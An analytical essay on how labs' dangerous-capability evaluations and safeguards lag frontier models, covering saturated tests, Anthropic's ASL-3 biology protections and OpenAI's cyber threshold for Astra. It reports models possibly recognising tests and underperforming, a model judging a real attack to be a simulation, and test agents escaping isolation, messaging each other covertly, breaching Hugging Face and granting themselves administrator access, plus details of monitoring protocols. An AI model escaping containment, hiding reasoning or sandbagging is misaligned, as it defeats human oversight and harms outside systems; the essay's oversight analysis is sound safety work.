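Labs usually rule out a dangerous capability on the basis of low scores. If a dangerous model would almost certainly pass a test, a model that fails it is probably safe. A pass is weaker evidence of danger, because harmless models can pass too. If a harmless model has a chance q of passing, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by at most 1/q. A pass can therefore raise the odds tenfold when q is 10%, but only by about 11% when q is 90%. As models' general abilities improve, q approaches 1 and the test becomes saturated.

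Anthropic ran into a version of this problem with biology in 2025. It introduced the ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 because higher scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, though it hadn't shown that the model would. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 0.221.

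Tests of AI research ability saturated at around the same time. Anthropic had already noted this in late 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the Opus 4.6 system card, describes a test in which the model had to make a program run faster. With one experimental setup, Opus 4.6 made it 427 times as fast, past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. By September, recent models had beaten the best human results on many of these tests, and Anthropic didn't run them on Mythos 5.1.

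Saturation can also make a worrying result easy to dismiss. In a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. That may well be right, but the test was not worth running if neither a low score nor a high one could have changed the company's mind.

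### From scores to judgment

Once models pass the tests, a company can either treat the threshold as met, as Anthropic did for biology in 2025, or find another argument that the model is below it. Anthropic needed such an argument for Opus 4.6 because most of its autonomy evaluations had saturated, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The company relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

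METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field, both after the release. Anthropic was probably right, but it decided before the best evidence was available.

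The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was less favorable to Anthropic. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR couldn't settle whether they had, even after seeing a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data.

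Judgments about biology have also become harder. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but in the system card, *Claude Fable 5*, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if there were no safeguards. Anthropic made the same decision for Mythos 5.1, largely because experts had noticed weaknesses such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgment. Mythos 5.1 had passed at least one preset mark on both Dyno tests, but these marks only signal notable ability and don't decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

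Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold but asked what result would have put it above. In that model's 16-hour exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

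Before the next exercise, Anthropic could state which feasibility score would make it treat the threshold as met. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but setting it in advance would make a high score harder to explain away. Anthropic could still change the number between models, so it wouldn't have to return to the fixed tests it abandoned in 2024.

### Building the next test

A new test has to be hard enough to last. Suppose a lab takes B months to build a test and wants to use it for U months, while the time horizon of the best models doubles every τ months. If the best model can now handle tasks that take a person h hours, the new test needs tasks of about

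L = h × 2^((B + U)/τ)

hours. With six months to build the test and six months of use, the tasks have to be about 3.3 times as long as h if horizons double every seven months. At a doubling time of 131 days, they have to be 6.9 times as long. If h is 16 hours, that means tasks of about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks for each person in the comparison group. Longer tasks also take longer to try out on people. This increases B, so the tasks have to be longer still.

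The task set METR introduced in January 2026 worked well on the best models for only about two months, and the update with longer tasks took about eight more months.

Labs can save time by building evaluations from work that people have already done. Anthropic's internal test CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The engineers' work supplies the answers, so nobody has to be paid to attempt the tasks again. Anthropic also set a threshold in advance of 85%, the lowest score it thinks a model that could replace its research staff would get. Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

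A lab can also get more use out of an old test by scoring it differently. On the RNA task, Anthropic now looks at how well models predict the best 5% of sequences, because the overall score no longer separated recent models well. But even small changes to a test can make comparisons harder. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions, two models switched places: Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, so the test can't be used to rank its leading models.

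### Models that recognize a test

A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Anthropic says in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". The limitations it lists in its August 2026 Risk Report include the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Failing a test can be much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models sometimes recognize the test and hold back. Suppose a harmless model fails a test half the time, while a dangerous one fails only 1% of the time. If a model fails, the odds that it is dangerous fall 50-fold. But if the dangerous model sometimes holds back, so that it fails 20% of the time, the same result lowers the odds only 2.5-fold. The testers would see the same score in both cases, so they would need separate evidence about the model's behavior to know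 how much to trust the score.

Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5.1 had deliberately underperformed and found none. One way to check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. However, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in that reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office quoted the company's account of an incident with Mythos 5. The model had worked out that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". It acted more dangerously because it thought it was in a test. A model's beliefs about its surroundings can therefore distort results in either direction, so a company can't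 correct for them by assuming that every score is too low.

Test recognition matters most for thresholds that concern whether a model would undermine its developers, because a model with that aim has a reason to hide it. To do badly on purpose in a trial like Hong and colleagues', a model would have to give subtly bad advice to dozens of people for weeks. That would be harder than deliberately failing a short test, but such a trial takes far longer.

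### Which delays testing explains

Much of the waiting in the dated cases happened after the tests were over.

| Delay | Length | What happened during it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late round of tests in 2024 | 3 days | Testing |
| OpenAI's firm determination on Astra, after the failed rule-out | 25 days | More testing |
| Publication of the novice trial, after the last session | 180 days | Analysis and writing |
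| Publication of Anthropic's pilot risk report, after the main draft | 69 days | Review and editing |
| Discovery of the earliest incident in Anthropic's evaluations | About 3 months | Nobody had noticed it in the transcripts |
| Biology classifiers for Anthropic's contractors | About 11 months | The capability was already known |
| OpenAI's new framework text, after the determination on Astra | At least 78 days by November 18 | Writing |

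Testing clearly explains the first two delays, and OpenAI had begun strengthening its safeguards before it finished testing Astra.

Written risk assessments also add time. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) covers the risks as of early summer 2025. The company finished the main draft on August 20 and published the report on October 28, after an internal team and METR reviewed it. Part of that time was well spent, because outside review makes such a report more credible, but models can change a good deal in the meantime. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a report a month behind events "would have seemed fine" a year earlier but now seemed to lag by quite a while.

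Anthropic could have found the incidents much earlier without building another test, because it had already run the evaluations and kept the records. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest incident happened in April 2026, and Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A faster way to search transcripts would have helped more than another test.

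The contractors' case is the hardest to excuse. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap in the company's biology classifiers lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had already decided in May 2025 that its models needed this protection, so it wasn't waiting for an evaluation result. The contractors were a much smaller group than the public, which probably limited the danger, but the delay came from how Anthropic applied its safeguards.

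A company can have safeguards running during the months it takes to determine exactly what a model can do. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, before the novice trial had begun and about nine months before its results appeared. The trial found no significant benefit to novices, so if Anthropic had waited for the results, it might have decided that it didn't need the protections yet. It also gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 broader biology safeguards than its weaker models, although it had decided that neither crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The drawback of this caution is that classifiers also block some legitimate research.

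## Biological weapons: from planned safeguards to safeguards in force

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included a threshold for biological weapons in their first safety frameworks, more than a year before any of them reported a model that might meet it. Between May and August 2025, each company released a model that came close enough to its threshold to cause concern, and announced stronger safeguards the same day. The public dates therefore show no delay. This makes the companies look somewhat faster than they were, but they did prepare for this capability before it arrived.

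### How Anthropic got ready

In September 2023, Anthropic promised stronger protections, called ASL-3, for any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. In October 2024, it adopted a more specific test: whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. At that time, the test also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

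Anthropic also described four layers of safeguards it was building for such a model: different levels of access for different users, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that examines conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and a procedure for fixing jailbreaks quickly. All four were part of ASL-3 when the company activated it 219 days later.

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it judged to be far enough below the ASL-3 threshold that ordinary protections were sufficient. But the model had improved on some weapons-related tests, and the company expected its successors to come near the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, even if it hadn't yet established that the model needed them. It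 wanted the protections ready early, and it expected the first version to need fixes.

That next model was Claude Opus 4. It clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modeling suggested a user might be able to synthesize something like COVID (Lovely, 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company left Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same generation, under the older protections.

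Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold if it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic couldn't rule it out for Opus 4, so its policy made the activation compulsory, although the company called it proactive. Its earlier decision to start preparing for a model whose test results it hadn't seen was voluntary.

Anthropic had prepared only one level ahead, because it had by then dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance. The company pointed out to Lovely that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, but it had originally promised to define the tests that would warn of them as well. Anthropic therefore ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4 without first publishing what evidence would have shown that the model needed it.

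### What ASL-3 consists of

Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts, who stressed that making a biological weapon takes a long time, often fails, and usually involves at least one especially hard step. An attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's protections on many different questions. It didn't try to block every fact that might be useful, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

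The classifiers are language models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful content. To train them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into those that are prohibited, clearly permissible, or permissible but close to prohibited, then generated artificial examples of each. It aims to strengthen the classifiers against a new universal jailbreak within days to weeks.

The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft, using more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The company also limits how fast data can leave its systems, so a large model takes a long time to copy and the company has more time to notice a theft. These data limits weren't in the plans it published in October 2024.

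The coverage had two important gaps. At first, the classifiers looked only for biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. They also didn't run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors until April 2026, as The Next Web reported. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of that name, notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons after disclosing the contractor gap, though not above "low". The date of May 22, 2025 for biology safeguards therefore applies only to the public product, not to the whole company.

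### The insider exclusion, eight days earlier

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on May 14, 2025. Its only listed change narrowed the range of insiders, meaning people who already have some access to the company's systems, that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, but still covered insiders without such access.

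Anthropic argued that mass misuse was more likely to follow from a jailbreak than from the theft of a model. It also said that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they hardly changed the risk.

Critics suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it couldn't meet the old one in time. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. If Anthropic reached that point before May 14, the older, stricter standard applied, and the company would have needed to meet it or use temporary measures. Anthropic didn't give the date in its May 22 announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ever in breach.

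They also doubted that insiders were a separate problem. Criminal hackers often take over an employee's account and use that person's access, and ASL-3 still had to protect against criminal hackers. Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to the weights, so a thief with one stolen account would still need someone else's approval. The actual security was therefore probably better than the minimum in the text. But in October 2024 the company had planned to simulate sophisticated insider attacks, which suggests that it took the threat more seriously then.

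The new definition caused a further dispute. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and that this should include teams at the cloud companies whose data centers run its models. Anthropic staff replied that the May 14 update put this threat out of scope. Habryka estimated that, on their reading, the definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers he asked had expected 50 to 100. One staff member disputed the larger number. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorized to access the weights themselves, and even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the text referred to systems that process the weights.

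Anthropic's reason for the exclusion is sound for amateur weapon-makers, since a terrorist group is much more likely to try a jailbreak than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. It is weaker over a longer period, because a stolen model could spread to many people who could use it without any classifiers. The timing was bad in any case, because Anthropic relaxed the standard eight days before first applying it, which makes it look as if the company failed the original. The wording was also so loose that Anthropic's own staff disagreed with readers about whom it excluded.

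### OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a few weeks later

In OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, one criterion for the High level in biology was that a model's help would let someone with basic training create a biological threat. In February 2025 the company reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. In April it released its o3 model with an automated monitor for dangerous biology requests, although it judged the model to be below High.

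On June 18, 2025, OpenAI warned publicly that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology. On July 17, it released the first model it treated that way, ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Like Anthropic, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold and was acting as a precaution. Its safeguards were also similar to Anthropic's. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower model then checks whether the answer is dangerous.

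The June warning gave outsiders 29 days' notice, while Anthropic's public statements gave only vaguer notice. Governments, biosecurity groups and DNA suppliers could in principle have used that time to prepare, though a month isn't long for any of them.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included a biosecurity threshold. The company also sets early-warning levels below its thresholds, so that a model triggers an alert before it becomes dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on August 1, 2025, was the first of its models to trigger the alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company added safeguards as a precaution and continued testing. This was a weaker finding than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because an alert doesn't imply that the model may have reached the threshold itself.

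| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the text (R) | September 19, 2023 | December 18, 2023 | May 17, 2024 |
| First public evidence of a model at or near it (C) | May 22, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | August 1, 2025 |
| Determination (D) | May 22, 2025 (may have reached it) | July 17, 2025 (may have reached it) | August 1, 2025 (early warning only) |
| Safeguards in force (S) | May 22, 2025; contractors, April 2026 | July 17, 2025; monitor from April | August 1, 2025 |
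| Text lag | −611 days | −577 days | −441 days |
| Detection lag, public dates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguard lag, public dates | 0; contractors, about 11 months | 0 | 0 |
| Longest likely safeguard lag | 87 days | 92 days | Not known |
| First evidence inside the company | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The negative text lags are the most reliable numbers in the table, because each company published its threshold on a known date. Anthropic's text lag is still well below zero, at −219 days, if the count starts with the more specific wording of October 2024.

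The zeros come from companies publishing everything together, although their staff must have seen the evidence earlier. The last model each company judged to be below the threshold limits how much earlier. If Anthropic was right on February 24, 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold, the capability first appeared in a later model, so at most 87 days passed before the safeguards were running. For OpenAI, the same calculation from the release of o3 gives at most 92 days. Each limit holds only if the company judged the earlier model correctly, and neither covers employees, who may have used early versions of the new model without classifiers.

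Anthropic also had a target that would have shortened the delay. Under version 2.2, it aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic met this target because they don't have the internal dates.

### The next threshold: novel weapons

The 2025 safeguards deal with amateurs making known weapons. Anthropic's next threshold, which concerns skilled teams making new weapons, began in version 2.1 as a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, for example by designing a novel weapon or greatly speeding up existing work.

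By early 2026, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a well-supported team make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under version 3.3, of May 26, 2026, a model instead has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Anthropic explained what it meant in footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programs. The experts number perhaps a few hundred worldwide. The baseline is a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023, so a team's reliance on a 2025 model doesn't make the threshold harder for a 2026 model to reach. To reach it, a model must enable the team to do everything from designing the biological agent to spreading it.

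Mowshowitz objected that the new wording covers only models that replace scarce experts, not those that help in other ways. A model could make a team's existing experts several times faster without replacing any of them. That might have met the old threshold if the weapon was destructive enough. However, the new wording also covers a model that could replace an expert on a COVID-scale weapon, which the old threshold left out.

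Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the revised threshold. It had found that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, which was close to the old standard. Anthropic might have made the same decision under the old text, because that text required more destructive weapons, but the decision would have been harder to defend.

Anthropic still applied stronger safeguards after the decision. It released the same model to the public as Fable 5, with certain biology and chemistry requests sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In version 2.2, Anthropic had listed this technique as a stopgap for a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready.

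Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards proved too broad. On August 7, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Requests from skilled attackers are hard to tell apart from ordinary science. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from snake venom, and warns that sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous tasks as normal research. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

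### Would the tests catch a sudden step?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and again judged that its model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. In the 16-hour planning exercise it uses for this decision, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But Anthropic found that the model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing studies that were only loosely relevant and overestimating how original a small variation was. Mowshowitz expects somebody to eventually find a way around such weaknesses, so he doubts that the exercise would reveal a sudden jump before it happened.

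Small gains on separate tests could mean a large jump in what a team can accomplish. Suppose a project has 20 stages, all of which have to succeed, and a team using the model gets each one right 80% of the time. The whole project then succeeds about 1% of the time. If the success rate per stage rises to 95%, the project succeeds about 36% of the time, or about 31 times as often. Real projects aren't this regular, and teams can retry a failed stage, but the jump could still be large.

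The jump might not need a new model. If poor judgment is the main weakness, a team could get past it by adding one person with good judgment, or by having several copies of the model criticize each other's plans. Anthropic would have to test such combinations to find out how close they come, which takes many skilled people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the same decision about Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depended heavily on such labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test it identified for the threshold was the RNA design task, from May. A company can't easily repeat a 16-hour exercise with teams of biologists every time somebody finds a better way to use an existing model.

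### Why early preparation worked for known weapons

Anthropic first concluded that an attacker would need long, repeated help to build a biological weapon. This threat model made the engineering problem smaller, because classifiers could target a narrow range of conversations and leave most discussion of biology unrestricted. If a single leaked fact had been enough to build a weapon, no classifier could have been accurate enough without also blocking a great deal of ordinary science.

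Anthropic also knew how to build the safeguard. It had published research on the classifiers by early 2025, and before releasing Opus 4 it had paid outsiders to attack them while they guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the time it needed the classifiers, most of the remaining work was to improve and repair them.

Deciding on ASL-3 in advance mattered just as much. Anthropic observed that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. If a company waits for that determination before adding safeguards, the delay will be longest when the danger is greatest. Anthropic's decision avoided this delay. It also weakened any temptation to find that Opus 4 was below the threshold, since the model would get the protections either way. The trial with novices suggests that the precaution was early, but Anthropic could have reversed it at any time.

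All of this was easier because the classifiers needed only moderate extra computing power and didn't stop Anthropic from selling the model. Protection against insiders would have been more burdensome, since it restricts how the company's own researchers work. Anthropic removed it from the standard eight days before the standard applied.

Novel biological weapons are a less favorable case. Anthropic has substantially reworded its threshold for them since first setting it, so its threat model is still changing. Its classifiers have to distinguish weapons scientists from vaccine researchers, who may ask nearly the same questions. Anthropic still adds safeguards before it is sure they are needed, but it relaxed those on Fable 5 after 59 days because of complaints about blocked research.

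## Cyberattack capabilities: from first warning to new safeguards

Companies had most of their biology safeguards ready before a model needed them, but OpenAI built many of its cyberattack safeguards late. Its first framework, published on December 18, 2023, already included a Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded 962 days later that Astra might have reached that level, and many of the safeguards for it date from the weeks around that conclusion. Anthropic faced the same danger without a cyber threshold in its policy.

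### What the Critical threshold covers

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, called zero-day exploits, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by a new method, given only a broad goal. The level below, High, covers models that make familiar kinds of attack easier to scale.

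A model that can hack may endanger its own lab before release, so safeguards for a Critical model have to start during development. In the framework, OpenAI listed its own infrastructure as a possible target, alongside military and industrial systems. It also noted that a model that could bypass isolation and monitoring might leave the company unable to track the model's other risks.

Testing makes containment harder because testers remove a model's refusals and filters to see its full abilities, then give it a difficult target and a lot of computing power. The main protection left is the isolation of the test environment, which a model capable of hacking may be able to break.

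### A year of warnings

OpenAI's tests showed rapid progress well before Astra. In one set of exercises, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*. OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach High, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High. By September, about a year after GPT-5's result, it had retired the exercises as saturated and no longer useful.

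The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on hacking problems with reduced safeguards. Agents, copies of a model working on their own, got out of the isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research network. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, was involved to some extent, but Astra was not.

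OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to May 12, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared file system. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages there and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. By July 11, the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI began investigating on July 19, linked its agents to the break-in the next day, and disclosed its role on July 21.

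OpenAI therefore noticed the intrusion 8 days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, 22 days after the June alert, and 68 days after the first note. It has accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May, so better communication might have shortened the delay more than another test would have. OpenAI's monitoring of internal training was incomplete in July 2026, and the company has since widened it.

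### From the failed rule-out to release

The Astra determination came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI deploys its first model treated as High for cyber | – |
| May 12 | First sign of the behavior behind the break-in | About 3 months |
| July 11 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | 60 |
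| July 19 | OpenAI detects the activity | 8 |
| August 6 | OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out Critical for Astra | 18 |
| August 7 | It publishes the conclusion and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new controls | 1 |
| August 18 | It describes its new safeguards and slower training | 11 |
| August 28 | It restarts its large reinforcement learning run | 10 |
| September 1 | It determines that Astra meets Critical | 4 |
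| September 3 | It releases Astra | 2 |

Astra went from failed rule-out to release in 28 days. The firm determination took 26 of them, or 25 counting from publication.

In its August 7 notice, OpenAI announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and stronger encryption for Astra's weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. According to the August 18 post, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detection. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

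The monitoring's 20% overhead applies to only part of OpenAI's computing, so *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". The overhead is still large for something that doesn't make a model more capable.

OpenAI staged Astra's release. A limited set of organizations in Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders, got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit under standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the settings for approved defenders.

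The restrictions also affect legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security, and that defenders would face more friction than it ultimately intended. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use strong models before attackers have them. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models are six to seven months behind in cyber ability. If that holds for Astra, the 28 days used up about a seventh of the window. That seems a reasonable trade for safeguards that OpenAI would otherwise have had to add after release.

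### How clear was the evidence that Astra was Critical?

The best evidence came from tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised for safety but couldn't suggest ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also developed an exploit for the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

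Benchmark results supported the same conclusion, but less strongly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in a JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, because in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. On a newer set of flaws, disclosed after its training data ended, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

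Irregular, an outside security company, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular's results make the determination less obvious than OpenAI's announcement suggests, though Irregular tested without internet access, which may explain part of the difference between its results and OpenAI's. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described success against two. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used the vagueness of "many" to argue that Astra fell short. OpenAI applied the label anyway, two days before a major release, which counts in its favor, whatever one thinks of its earlier precautions.

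### Did the safeguards come in time?

OpenAI had the new protections in place before Astra was widely available outside the company. Whether they came in time for internal use depends on which model first had the capability.

If the first evidence was the August 6 conclusion, OpenAI responded within a day by pausing whatever didn't meet its new controls. But the research model behind the July break-in had already found several unknown flaws and used them against two companies without a person directing it. This closely resembles the second way of reaching Critical. OpenAI never rated this model Critical, and the systems it broke into were arguably not hardened enough to qualify. Weaker evidence also dates from July 19, when a model from Astra's own family used material that other agents had left behind to make itself an administrator inside OpenAI's network.

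| First evidence of the capability | Days until the failed rule-out | Days until the August 7 pause and controls | Days until the large training run resumed under new requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 11: break-in | 26 | 27 | 48 |
| July 19: model from Astra's family | 18 | 19 | 40 |
| August 6: Astra's test results | 0 | 1 | 22 |

July 11 is probably the fairest starting date, because a real attack on a working company is better evidence of the ability than a benchmark score, even if it doesn't exactly fit the threshold's wording. Counting from then, the safeguard lag inside OpenAI was at least 27 days. The full set of requirements took 48 days, as the last column shows, but the run was on hold in the meantime, so this wasn't 48 days of unprotected training.

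In its defense, OpenAI reported on September 1 that retrospective tests showed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. It had deliberately left them off to measure the models' full abilities. If OpenAI is right, the problem was where it applied its safeguards, much like the gap in Anthropic's classifiers for contractors.

The 2025 framework didn't clearly close this gap. At the High capability level, it required safeguards against a misaligned model only for "large-scale internal deployment", and a test, even one with hundreds of agents, isn't obviously a deployment. OpenAI had written the rule for staff using a powerful model in their daily work, but the trouble came from an evaluation meant to protect people outside the company.

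### An alarm without a finished plan

The threshold did help, because OpenAI had decided years earlier that this ability would require protection during development and didn't have to debate the principle in August. Within a day of failing to rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, OpenAI had told the public and paused part of the work. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

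The break-in also led to some of the new safeguards. OpenAI began restricting its research systems immediately afterward, more than two weeks before the Astra finding, and the two-week training pause was also a response to the break-in. In response to the finding, OpenAI added monitoring for all of Astra's work with tools and applied the strictest level of security to Astra. Without the break-in, OpenAI would have started August with much less of this under way. The company told reporters that the changes were not simply a reaction to the break-in but part of a broader tightening as models improve. The order of events suggests that the break-in did more than the threshold to speed up the work, though the changes may also have been part of that broader tightening.

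Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to begin work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision. That rule should have led it to start earlier. About six months passed between its first High model and the failed rule-out on Astra. In biology, OpenAI had used a similar stage to warn the public and prepare. In cyber, it strengthened its protections against misuse with each release during those months, but paid too little attention to what its models might do inside its own network. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model that escaped.

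The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had partly anticipated this problem, calling the 2025 text "underspecified". OpenAI then had to add the missing details during an emergency, and by mid-November it still hadn't published the rewritten framework.

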